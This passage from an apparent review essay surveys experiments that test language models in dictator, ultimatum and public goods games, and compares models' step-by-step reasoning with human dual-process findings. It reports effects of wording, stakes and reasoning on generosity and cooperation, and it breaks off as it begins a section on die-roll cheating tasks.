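An equal split doesn't show why the model chose it. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment but multiplied the gifts before they reached the recipient. Suppose a dictator has $10 and the experimenter triples the gift. A dictator who wants equal outcomes gives $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. One who cares about the recipient's gain has a reason to give more than before, because the recipient now gets $3 for each dollar given. One who picks half because it is the obvious number still gives $5.

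GPT-3.5 behaved most like a dictator who picks the obvious number, so although Brookins and DeBacker described its behaviour correctly, fairness was probably the wrong explanation. Altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than a dislike of inequality did.

### How much the wording matters

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models choose an equal split. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and ran each wording ten times. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight versions of each. The units included currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

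Most models' answers centred on an equal split in every condition. When they departed from it, they usually gave more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. Only the small Qwen model tended to keep more. The models' average was therefore well above the human one. The spread of their answers also differed, because a large group of people give nothing and the models rarely did.

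Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but longer ones taken from real chatbots sometimes had a large effect. DeepSeek's and Grok's system prompts each made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. A researcher who tests a model through its developer interface with a one-line system prompt may therefore get different results from someone using the same model in a commercial product.

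Gemini was the most erratic. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It also gave a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout. A weakness of the method is that each model converted its own free-form answers into numbers, with no second judge to catch mistakes.

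### Larger sums

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, studied the effect of the amount of money more closely. Andersen and colleagues had earlier run an ultimatum experiment in villages in Northeast India with stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the instructions from that experiment and a version adapted for a dictator game, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees.

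The table shows the average gift in the dictator game as a percentage of the stake. Most figures come from 300 answers. The paper calls two of the models Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, but its appendix lists the identifiers of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 for them, so those two labels may be wrong.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 49.3 |
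| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4 | 47.0 | 30.9 | 44.8 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
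| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models have no common level of generosity, as the average share they gave ranged from almost nothing to almost half. Averaged over all five stakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 22 percent and GPT-5.1 gave 34 percent, both fairly close to the human figure of 28 percent. But GPT-5.1 gave 46 percent of the smallest sum, 13 percent of the middle one and 47 percent of the largest. No model's share fell steadily as the stakes rose, although the shares given by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 fell overall.

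The spread of the models' answers often differed from people's as well. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 50 percent in all 300 runs at 20 rupees and exactly 20 percent in all 300 at 2,000. At 20,000 rupees it gave 35 percent on average, with the standard error expected if half the answers were 20 percent and half were 50 percent. In half of the prompts, the model was told that it already had 493 rupees, so that line may have determined which amount it gave.

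These results are hard to compare directly with Engel's. Polachek and colleagues told the models to respond as if they were human, but also pointed out that a proposer would earn the most money by giving the minimum. Andersen and colleagues had chosen similar wording to encourage low offers. Polachek and colleagues also had no human results for their dictator version.

In the ultimatum version, people's average offers in India fell from 24 percent at 20 rupees to 17, 14 and then 12 percent as the stakes rose, though only 24 people made offers at the highest stake. Across these four stakes, Opus 4.1 offered 20 percent on average, almost the same as the human average of 19. But its offers at the individual stakes were 23, 37, 8 and 14 percent, so they did not fall steadily as people's did.

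Five of the ten models, including GPT-4 and Sonnet 4.5, gave more on average as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, even though only an ultimatum responder can reject a low offer. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning. The instructions may partly explain the result, since the ultimatum version explained at length why a responder should accept any positive amount.

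A small change to the ultimatum prompt also had large effects. The prompt already began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and repeating that request just before the answer raised Opus 4.1's offers by about 21 percentage points and Kimi K1.5's by about 30. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell instead, to exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 runs, whatever the stake.

Other models responded to stakes more as people do. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) had six models split sums of $10 to $10,000 in an ultimatum game. Four offered a smaller share as the sum grew. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change significantly, and Gemma 3's rose. Both the models and the instructions differed from those in the Indian design, so it's unclear which explains the more human-like pattern.

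Models can also appear to respond to stakes when they are responding to the order of the questions. In a 2025 paper, Polachek and colleagues asked models to play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by keeping their money but both do better if both share. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated most in the first round, whatever its stake. If the researchers had always started with the smallest stake, cooperation would have fallen as stakes rose, as it does in people, but because of the order of the rounds.

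### Can a stable preference explain the gifts?

Economists often explain sharing by assuming that people dislike inequality. In the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player who receives $x_i$ while the other receives $x_j$ has utility

$$U_i(x_i,x_j)=\begin{cases}x_i-\alpha\,(x_j-x_i) & \text{if } x_i<x_j\\ x_i-\beta\,(x_i-x_j) & \text{if } x_i\ge x_j\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and $\beta$ how much they dislike having more. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, give typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 to 0.3 for $\beta$.

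If a dictator with $10 and a $\beta$ of 0.25 keeps everything, the gap is $10 and the dictator's utility is $10 - 0.25 \times 10 = 7.5$. Splitting equally leaves no gap and gives a utility of 5, so this dictator gives nothing. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, keeping everything gives a utility of only $10 - 0.6 \times 10 = 4$, so the dictator gives half.

The theory predicts that a dictator gives nothing when $\beta$ is below 0.5, because the loss of each dollar outweighs the reduction in inequality. When $\beta$ is above 0.5, the reduction in inequality outweighs the lost dollar until the split is equal, so the dictator gives half. At exactly 0.5, every gift from nothing to half is equally good. The size of the stake doesn't change these predictions, because multiplying the sum by ten also multiplies every utility by ten.

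DeepSeek-R1's gifts fit a low $\beta$ and GPT-4's fit a high one. Sonnet 4.5's do not fit any single value, because a dictator who prefers to give half of 200 rupees should also prefer to give half of 2,000. Gifts of more than half, which Einwiller and colleagues often saw, are even harder to explain because they would require a negative $\alpha$, which means a preference for having less than the other player.

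The theory doesn't fit people perfectly either. By Engel's figures, about 40 percent of people give something other than nothing, half or everything. A different kind of utility function allows for this by making people pay a psychological cost for falling short of a social norm. The version that Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe makes that cost rise with the square of the shortfall. For a $10 dictator game in which the norm is to give $5, a gift of $g$ up to that amount has the utility

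$$u(g)=10-g-\gamma\,(5-g)^2$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the dictator cares about the norm. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, giving nothing is worth 3.75, giving $5 is worth 5, and giving $3 is worth 6, the most of any gift. This function can explain a gift of 30 percent, but it still can't explain a gift above the norm, which costs money without reducing the psychological cost any further.

Researchers can fit parameters to a model's choices even when the theory describes those choices badly. Corazzini and colleagues estimated an $\alpha$ of 0.454 and a $\beta$ of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in the ultimatum game. $\alpha$ measures aversion to having less than the other player, and $\beta$ measures aversion to having more. People usually have a higher $\alpha$ than $\beta$, but Gemma-7B appears more averse to having more. A responder with an $\alpha$ of 0.454 would reject an offer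 of $1 out of $10, because accepting is worth $1 - 0.454 \times 8 \approx -2.6$ and rejecting is worth zero. But they report that Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer, so the estimated $\alpha$ does not describe how it responds to low offers.

### Does it matter whose money it is?

Models' preferences might look unstable because the experiments change something the models treat as important, perhaps who owns the money. Araujo and Uhlig asked models either to play for themselves or to advise a person who was playing. They estimated from a regression that Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but 20 percent when it advised a person playing against an AI. Three other models also made lower offers when advising a person, though the differences were much smaller.

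This makes some sense, because a model loses nothing it could use when it gives away its own imaginary money, but giving away a user's money makes the user poorer. A model that is generous in a dictator game may therefore bargain quite hard for a client.

Niszczota and Antoniou asked what people would want from such a model. They showed 1,153 people in the United Kingdom all eleven ways to divide £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had made the split, and the rest read that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. Participants rated how socially appropriate each split was, on a scale coded from −1 to 1. They could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what others would think instead of their own opinion.

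Participants rated the equal split highest whether a person or a model had made it, so people apply the same norm to both. However, they rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model had made them. The rating for the equal split fell by 0.20 points, about as much as for a gift of £4 (0.21) and twice as much as for a gift of nothing (0.10). Some of the disapproval therefore seems to be about delegating the decision at all, rather than the amount. Even so, the drop was larger on average for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

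In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject ultimatum offers. They considered rejecting a low offer about equally acceptable whether a person or a model had made it, but they considered rejecting an offer of more than half more acceptable when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model being too generous with the money of the person it represents. If so, people would not want an assistant that handles their money to choose the very generous splits that some models choose. However, the study measured only judgments of what is appropriate, and people may not act on them.

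### Altruism or the proper answer?

A model that gives half might value the recipient's gain, or it might have learned that half is the proper answer. The norm study supports the second explanation. People rate an equal split as the most appropriate choice, but only about one in six dictators makes it. Many models split equally more often than people do. A person who splits equally gives up real money and a model doesn't, so the model has less reason to depart from the norm.

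DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in the ultimatum game contains more direct signs of a search for the proper answer. One example includes the line "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally". Another alternates between one rupee, which the instructions seemed to favour, and the larger offers that people usually make, and includes speculation about which answer the user wanted. Both examples end with an offer of five rupees out of twenty, although the model's most common offer overall was one. Araujo and Uhlig, however, found little sign of copying from published experiments in their models' explanations. Written explanations are too weak as evidence to settle the question.

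A model whose giving changes with wording could still be altruistic, because people's giving also depends on context. For example, it changes when dictators are allowed to take money. Some of these influences may transfer to models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness in reasoning models raised their gifts, as it does in people, although the results for conversational models were less consistent. Context is a less convincing explanation for a difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin", because the recipient gets the same thing either way.

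Gifts of more than half count against the idea that models simply repeat the human norm, because people rate those gifts as less appropriate than an equal split. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human ratings has made some models excessively polite. Such a model might have learned a separate norm, that assistants should put the other person first. But if the norm can be half for one model and nearly everything for another, an explanation based on norms could fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would need to measure each model's norm separately, perhaps by having the model rate the appropriateness of the eleven splits from the norm study before it plays.

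The best evidence for altruism is still how GPT-4o's giving changed when Dodivers and Rafai varied how much each gift was worth to the recipient. A model that always gave half would have kept giving half, and one that equalised payouts would have responded differently. But a model that had learned to maximise the total payout would also give more when gifts are multiplied. Choices alone may not distinguish that rule from concern for the recipient, which is one reason to study the internal features behind giving, as *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

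## Is a model's step-by-step reasoning like human deliberation?

On simple gambles, reasoning models follow expected value more closely than most conversational models do. People may also follow it more closely when they stop to work out the odds, so one could compare a model's direct answer to human intuition and its written reasoning to deliberation. If the comparison held, psychological findings about when thinking helps or harms people would also predict when reasoning helps or harms a model. Researchers have tested the comparison on problems with a right answer and on games about cooperation.

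### Fast and slow thinking in people

Dual-process theory holds that human choices come from fast intuition and slower deliberation. It has many versions. In the one Capraro (2019) adopts in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, fast, automatic processes supply a default response, and slower processes, which rely on working memory, sometimes override it.

Nobody can see which process produced a person's answer, so experimenters try to favour one or the other:

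- *Time pressure.* Participants must answer within a few seconds, which leaves less room for deliberation.
- *Forced delay.* Participants must wait before they can submit an answer, which gives them time to deliberate.
- *Memory load.* Participants hold a string of digits in mind while they choose, which occupies the working memory that deliberation needs.
- *Priming.* The experimenter tells participants to rely on emotion or on reason, or has them write about a time when one of these served them well.

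These methods all have weaknesses. Capraro notes that participants under time pressure can start deliberating while they read the instructions, and that the usual limit of five to ten seconds is long for an intuition. Some people miss the deadline, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count them. A memory task can hinder deliberation but can't encourage it. Priming may just lead people to give the answer they think an emotional or rational person would give.

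### What would the counterparts be in a model?

For a model, the closest equivalent to time pressure is an instruction to answer without explanation or a setting that switches reasoning off, and the closest equivalent to a forced delay is a request for step-by-step reasoning. Making a model wait ten seconds would do nothing, because it computes only while it processes or produces text.

Memory load has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model can draw on the whole conversation each time it produces a token, so a string of digits in the prompt wouldn't use up a small working memory as it does in a person. It would mainly test how well the model ignores irrelevant text.

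One advantage of studying models is that researchers can usually check whether the model wrote out any reasoning. But the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning even when told to answer directly.

It is also unclear how to interpret a direct answer, one that a model gives without visible reasoning. Dual-process theory assumes two kinds of process in people, whereas in a model the same network computes every token of both the reasoning and the final answer. Reasoning gives that network more text to work from. A direct answer is not necessarily naive, because a model that has learned from thousands of worked solutions may be able to go straight to the right answer, much as an accountant may see at a glance that a total is wrong. Recent versions of dual-process theory accept that people, too, can grasp simple logic intuitively.

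### The bat and the ball

Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in all. The bat costs $1 more than the ball, so what is the price of the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x + 1$, so

$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10$$

and the ball costs 5 cents. The problem belongs to the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each question in the test has a tempting wrong answer, and psychologists usually treat a high score as a sign of deliberation, although it also depends on skill with numbers.

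Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 150 problems of this kind to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and gave each of 455 people a sample of the problems. They wrote new problems because the models had probably seen the originals in training. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The table shows the results, in percent, for people and the three most advanced models.

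| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The earliest models rarely gave the intuitive but wrong answer, because they seldom interpreted the question well enough to produce it. GPT-3 gave that answer more often than people did, and GPT-4 never gave it.

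The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working without being asked. To test whether this explained their success, Hagendorff and colleagues first asked GPT-3 to use algebra. Its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its other mistakes nearly tripled because it often chose a bad method or made errors in applying a good one. They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. GPT-4 still got 88 percent right, and GPT-3.5's score did not change significantly.

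Written reasoning helped, but GPT-4 mostly answered correctly without it. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the newer models had "well-developed intuition". They produced something similar in GPT-3 by putting solved problems of the same type in the prompt. For the bat-and-ball type, about 30 examples raised its share of correct direct answers from zero to 78 percent.

Accuracy on another type of problem rose from 2 to 92 percent with only two examples. In one such problem, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the model must work out how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets. The answer is 7 hours, which a model can get by repeating the number it has seen most often. Some weaker models had answered these problems correctly for that reason. A correct direct answer may therefore come from a shortcut rather than understanding.

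GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this test stopped being hard for leading models years ago. It is still useful as a record of how answers given without written reasoning went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right within a few model generations.

### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

Writing out the working helps both people and models with algebra, but this is weak evidence that they share a process, since it would help almost any system that makes arithmetic mistakes. Tasks where thinking makes people perform worse are a better test. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six such tasks from the psychological literature, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that the reasoning also made models perform worse on three of them.

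In the first task, learning an artificial grammar, participants see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether a new string follows them too. People do worse when they try to put the rules into words, though not in every study. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5 to 64.4 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. On a subset of the problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o scored 94 percent answering directly. Most other models also got worse with step-by-step reasoning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not change significantly.

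The second task was recognising a face. People who describe a face in words are worse at picking it out later. Liu and colleagues showed models a face and asked them to find the same person among five images that all fitted the same description. All six models scored lower with step-by-step reasoning, although one drop was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's score fell from 64 to 51 percent.

In the third, participants learned to assign one of two labels to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. Memorising the plates is the quickest way to learn the labels, but people who have to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and struggle with the exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to learn the labels when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first.

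The vehicle task also gives some evidence that GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake as people when it reasoned. Its accuracy levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score a player would get by applying the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. Reasoning did not inevitably cause this mistake, since the harm disappeared when the prompt strongly directed the model to match licence plates.

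### Why the other harms did not carry over

Liu and colleagues had expected the human findings on the other three tasks to transfer less well to models, because the harm deliberation did to people's performance seemed to come from limitations that models don't have.

One task asked participants to judge whether two statements contradicted each other. People get worse at this if they first explain how both statements could be true. On one set of problems, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53 to 94 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned formal logic in training, whereas the original study deliberately recruited people with no training in it. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best without reasoning, got slightly worse with it on most of the problems.

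In another task, which involved tilting glasses of water, people judge the angle better by imagining the movement than by talking it through. Step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference to any model's performance. A model has no experience of holding a glass, so it probably doesn't have a better, nonverbal method that reasoning could disrupt.

The last task was choosing an apartment. In the original experiment, people saw 48 statements about four apartments, with four seconds for each statement, and they chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. The models could refer back to every statement and add up the advantages, so reasoning mostly helped. When the best apartment was only slightly better than the next best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50 to 62 percent.

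The apartment result may not be a failure of transfer, because people may not show the effect either. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a large replication and found no benefit from distraction. There is stronger evidence for the face effect, which many laboratories reproduced in a joint replication in 2014.

Liu and colleagues also accept that their changes to the tasks could explain the differences between people and models. A model that had to remember the apartments might have done worse after deliberating. They had also altered the tasks in which deliberation hurt both people and models. In the vehicle experiment, for example, people explained each label after they learned it, while the models reasoned before they guessed.

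Human research was still a good guide to where step-by-step reasoning might hurt a model's performance. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had an average drop in performance as large as theirs. The test overstates the certainty of this finding, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and aren't independent, but the drops themselves are large.

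Later studies have found similar harms in tasks that weren't chosen because of a known effect in people. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models made more mistakes on problems about other people's beliefs when they reasoned for longer. The length itself probably did some harm, because limiting it reduced the mistakes, which wouldn't be expected if harder problems had only prompted longer reasoning. People and models can both overthink, but only tasks like the vehicle experiment offer any evidence of whether they do so for the same reason.

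### The payoffs in a public goods game

In a public goods game, whether reasoning helps depends on what the player is trying to achieve. Suppose that four players have 100 points each, and each decides whether to contribute them all or keep them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all four, including those who kept their points. If player $i$ contributes $c_i$, that player ends up with

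$$\pi_i = 100 - c_i + \frac{2}{4}\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

Each point a player contributes gives half a point to each of the four players, including the contributor. The table shows what one player earns.

| Number of others who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money and plays once should keep them. But if all four players keep their points, they get 100 each instead of the 200 they would get if they all contributed.

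The same holds for other group sizes as long as the multiplier is more than 1 and less than the number of players. But if the game is repeated, a player who keeps everything in the first round may lose more later, when the others stop contributing.

### Do people cooperate by intuition?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a public goods game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. They concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish, which they summed up as "spontaneous giving and calculated greed".

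Rand and colleagues later proposed the social heuristics hypothesis to explain this. In daily life people usually meet again, so cooperation tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. They bring the habit into the laboratory, and it takes some thought to see that a single anonymous game is different. Capraro reports that Rand and colleagues also found that the effect came from people who had never played such a game before. This fits the hypothesis, because experienced players have had a chance to unlearn the habit.

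Other researchers soon questioned the 2012 analysis because it left out people who missed the deadline. Suppose that, whatever the experimenter does, 60 percent of people decide quickly and contribute 60 percent of their money, while the other 40 percent decide slowly and contribute 40 percent. If the experimenter drops the slow deciders from the time-pressure group, that group averages 60 percent, while the delay group, which keeps everyone, averages 52 percent. Time pressure then seems to raise contributions by 8 percentage points, even though it changed no one's choice.

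In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication in which 21 laboratories repeated one of the 2012 experiments, with the analysis planned in advance. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. With everyone included, contributions were 0.4 percentage points lower under time pressure, which is practically zero. When the researchers excluded people who had broken the time limits, as the 2012 study had, contributions were about 10 points higher under time pressure. But if the third who met the deadline gave 10 points more because of the pressure, the whole group should still have given about 3 points more, even if the pressure had little effect on those who missed the deadline.

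A 2020 meta-analysis by Amalie Kvarven and colleagues covered 82 experiments with more than 29,000 people and every common way of encouraging intuition. It found a small positive effect on cooperation overall, but no detectable effect without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Participants in those six could also most easily have guessed what answer the researchers expected. At best, then, encouraging intuition makes people slightly more cooperative, and only with certain methods.

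### Li and Shirado's experiments

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether models show the pattern Rand and colleagues described. They gave GPT-4o the four-player game in the table above, 100 times for each condition. It contributed 96 percent of the time when it answered in a single step. Its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent when they required five or six reasoning steps, and was 33 percent with 15 steps. In one five-step run, the model worked out the outcomes of contributing and of keeping its points, compared them, and ended by maximising its own interest.

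Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by a similar amount. This is weaker evidence, because the request can look like a hint that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so a model that treated the request as a hint would have switched to keeping its points.

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from five model families in several games. The table shows how often each version cooperated in 100 runs of the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, and the average share it gave away in a dictator game. Each cell lists the non-reasoning version's figure first.

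| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 | 41% / 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 64 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50% / 10% |

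Every reasoning version cooperated less in every game, but by very different amounts. The first three pairs compare separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude and Qwen comparisons are cleaner because researchers can switch reasoning on or off in the same model. In the public goods game, reasoning removed all of Qwen's cooperation but hardly any of Claude's, so the effect of reasoning on cooperation must depend heavily on the model's training.

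DeepSeek-V3's results count against the idea that models are spontaneously generous. When it answered without reasoning, it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 of 100 public goods games, yet it gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game.

Two features of the design also make the results harder to interpret. Contributing was always option A, so a model that favoured the first option would look cooperative. Li and Shirado recommend that future studies vary the order. The prompts described future interaction as uncertain, and if the game might continue, keeping the points isn't clearly the best choice for a selfish player.

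To see what would happen if it did continue, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds. Each contribution of 100 points becomes 200, so a group can gain at most 4,000 points, which requires every model to contribute in every round. The reported earnings appear to measure this gain. Groups made up only of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups made up only of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds because it kept its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less.

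### Is it the reasoning or the training?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found less cooperation in reasoning models, this time in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose one of two groups. Members could pay to reward or punish each other in one group but not in the other. The tokens that members contributed to their group were multiplied by 1.6 and shared among them.

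Conversational models contributed 14 to 19 tokens per round on average, while o1-mini contributed about 5. But the reasoning model o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, so this trend is uncertain, but contributions would have fallen if more reasoning simply led to less cooperation.

All the models, including the conversational ones, had to justify their decisions in writing. Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost everything and explained that this would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. The claim about its own earnings is wrong if only direct payoffs count, because a contributor in a group of seven gets back only about 0.23 of each token. The explanation also mentioned possible rewards from other players, which is a better reason. A model that writes out its reasons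 can therefore still cooperate, even if it does so only because its reasoning is poor.

Llama contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues on which the game was based. But the two groups kept cooperation going in quite different ways. People used punishment more than reward, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1, while Llama used almost no punishment.

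### Newer models defect either way

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested more recent models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When the models played the games only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a newer version of Qwen3-30B nearly always chose the selfish option. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. Only GPT-4o, by then an old model, cooperated about half the time, and it still kept its points in about 80 percent of public goods games.

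This seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its total points, which Li and Shirado did not do, so a model that chose the selfish option was following instructions. Tewolde and colleagues also asked every model except the non-reasoning version of Gemini to think step by step, so that model provides their only evidence on direct answers.

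GPT-4o's results in the two studies conflict less than they appear to. In *CoopEval*, it was told to maximise points and asked to reason, and it cooperated in about 20 percent of public goods games. In Li and Shirado's study, it was given 15 reasoning steps but wasn't told to maximise points, and it cooperated in 33 percent of public goods games.

Gemini 2.0 Flash always contributed when it answered directly in Li and Shirado's game, but Gemini 3 Flash defected when it answered directly in *CoopEval*. The newer model may have lost the cooperative default, or *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise points may have overridden it. Testing Gemini 3 Flash with Li and Shirado's wording would show which explanation is right.

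If the default has changed, training is the likely reason. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. A model trained on many examples that end in "keep the points" could learn to give that answer directly. Something similar may explain why GPT-4 could solve the bat-and-ball problems without writing out the algebra. It may also explain why recent GPT models follow expected value even with their reasoning switched off. A model's answers without reasoning would then partly reflect the reasoning of earlier models.

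### What is left of the resemblance?

Li and Shirado's results match the 2012 claim about humans in direction, but that claim has not held up well. If time pressure has no effect on human cooperation, GPT-4o's drop of 63 percentage points is a difference between models and people. Even the original experiment that the 21 laboratories repeated found an effect of only 15 points.

A simpler explanation than dual-process theory is that asking a model for reasoning steps leads it to analyse the game the way a textbook does. The public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma are common examples in game theory, and the standard analysis of a single round ends in defection. GPT-4o's five-step run follows that analysis closely. A person who has never studied game theory and is told to wait ten seconds may not reason this way. The models' training text may also include the 2012 claim, which would teach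 them that careful thinkers defect, and Li and Shirado don't rule this out.

They suggest that training on human feedback makes models' default answers friendly, and that reasoning techniques come partly from research on competitive games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This would explain why Claude and Qwen differ so much, if their developers trained them differently, but nobody has tested it directly. The explanation doesn't depend on models having two kinds of thinking.

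Reasoning doesn't always make models selfish either. In Li and Shirado's ultimatum game, a player interested only in points would accept any offer above zero, but DeepSeek-R1 demanded at least 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3. The models in *CoopEval* also cooperated much more when cooperation could benefit them. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in single games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that rewarded cooperation. Most of their explanations still cited their own payoff. Calculation led these models to defect in one game and cooperate in another, so their behaviour in single games is a poor guide to how they would act in a lasting relationship, and it can't show whether they would lie for a gain.

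## Do models cheat in the tasks that reveal cheating in people?

Lying for gain is hard to study because liars usually hide it. In 2013 Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published a way around this problem, the die-roll task. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives a payment that depends on the report. The experimenter never finds out whether a particular person lied. But a fair die shows each number about one time in six, so if a large group reports the best-paid number far more often than that, some of its members must have lied.

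### Estimating lies from a group

Suppose that a six pays the most and that 30 percent of a large group report one. Only about 16.7 percent should have rolled it. If the only people who lie about a six are those who rolled something else, and a share $\ell$ of them do so, then

$$0.30=\frac{1}{6}+\frac{5}{6}\,\ell$$

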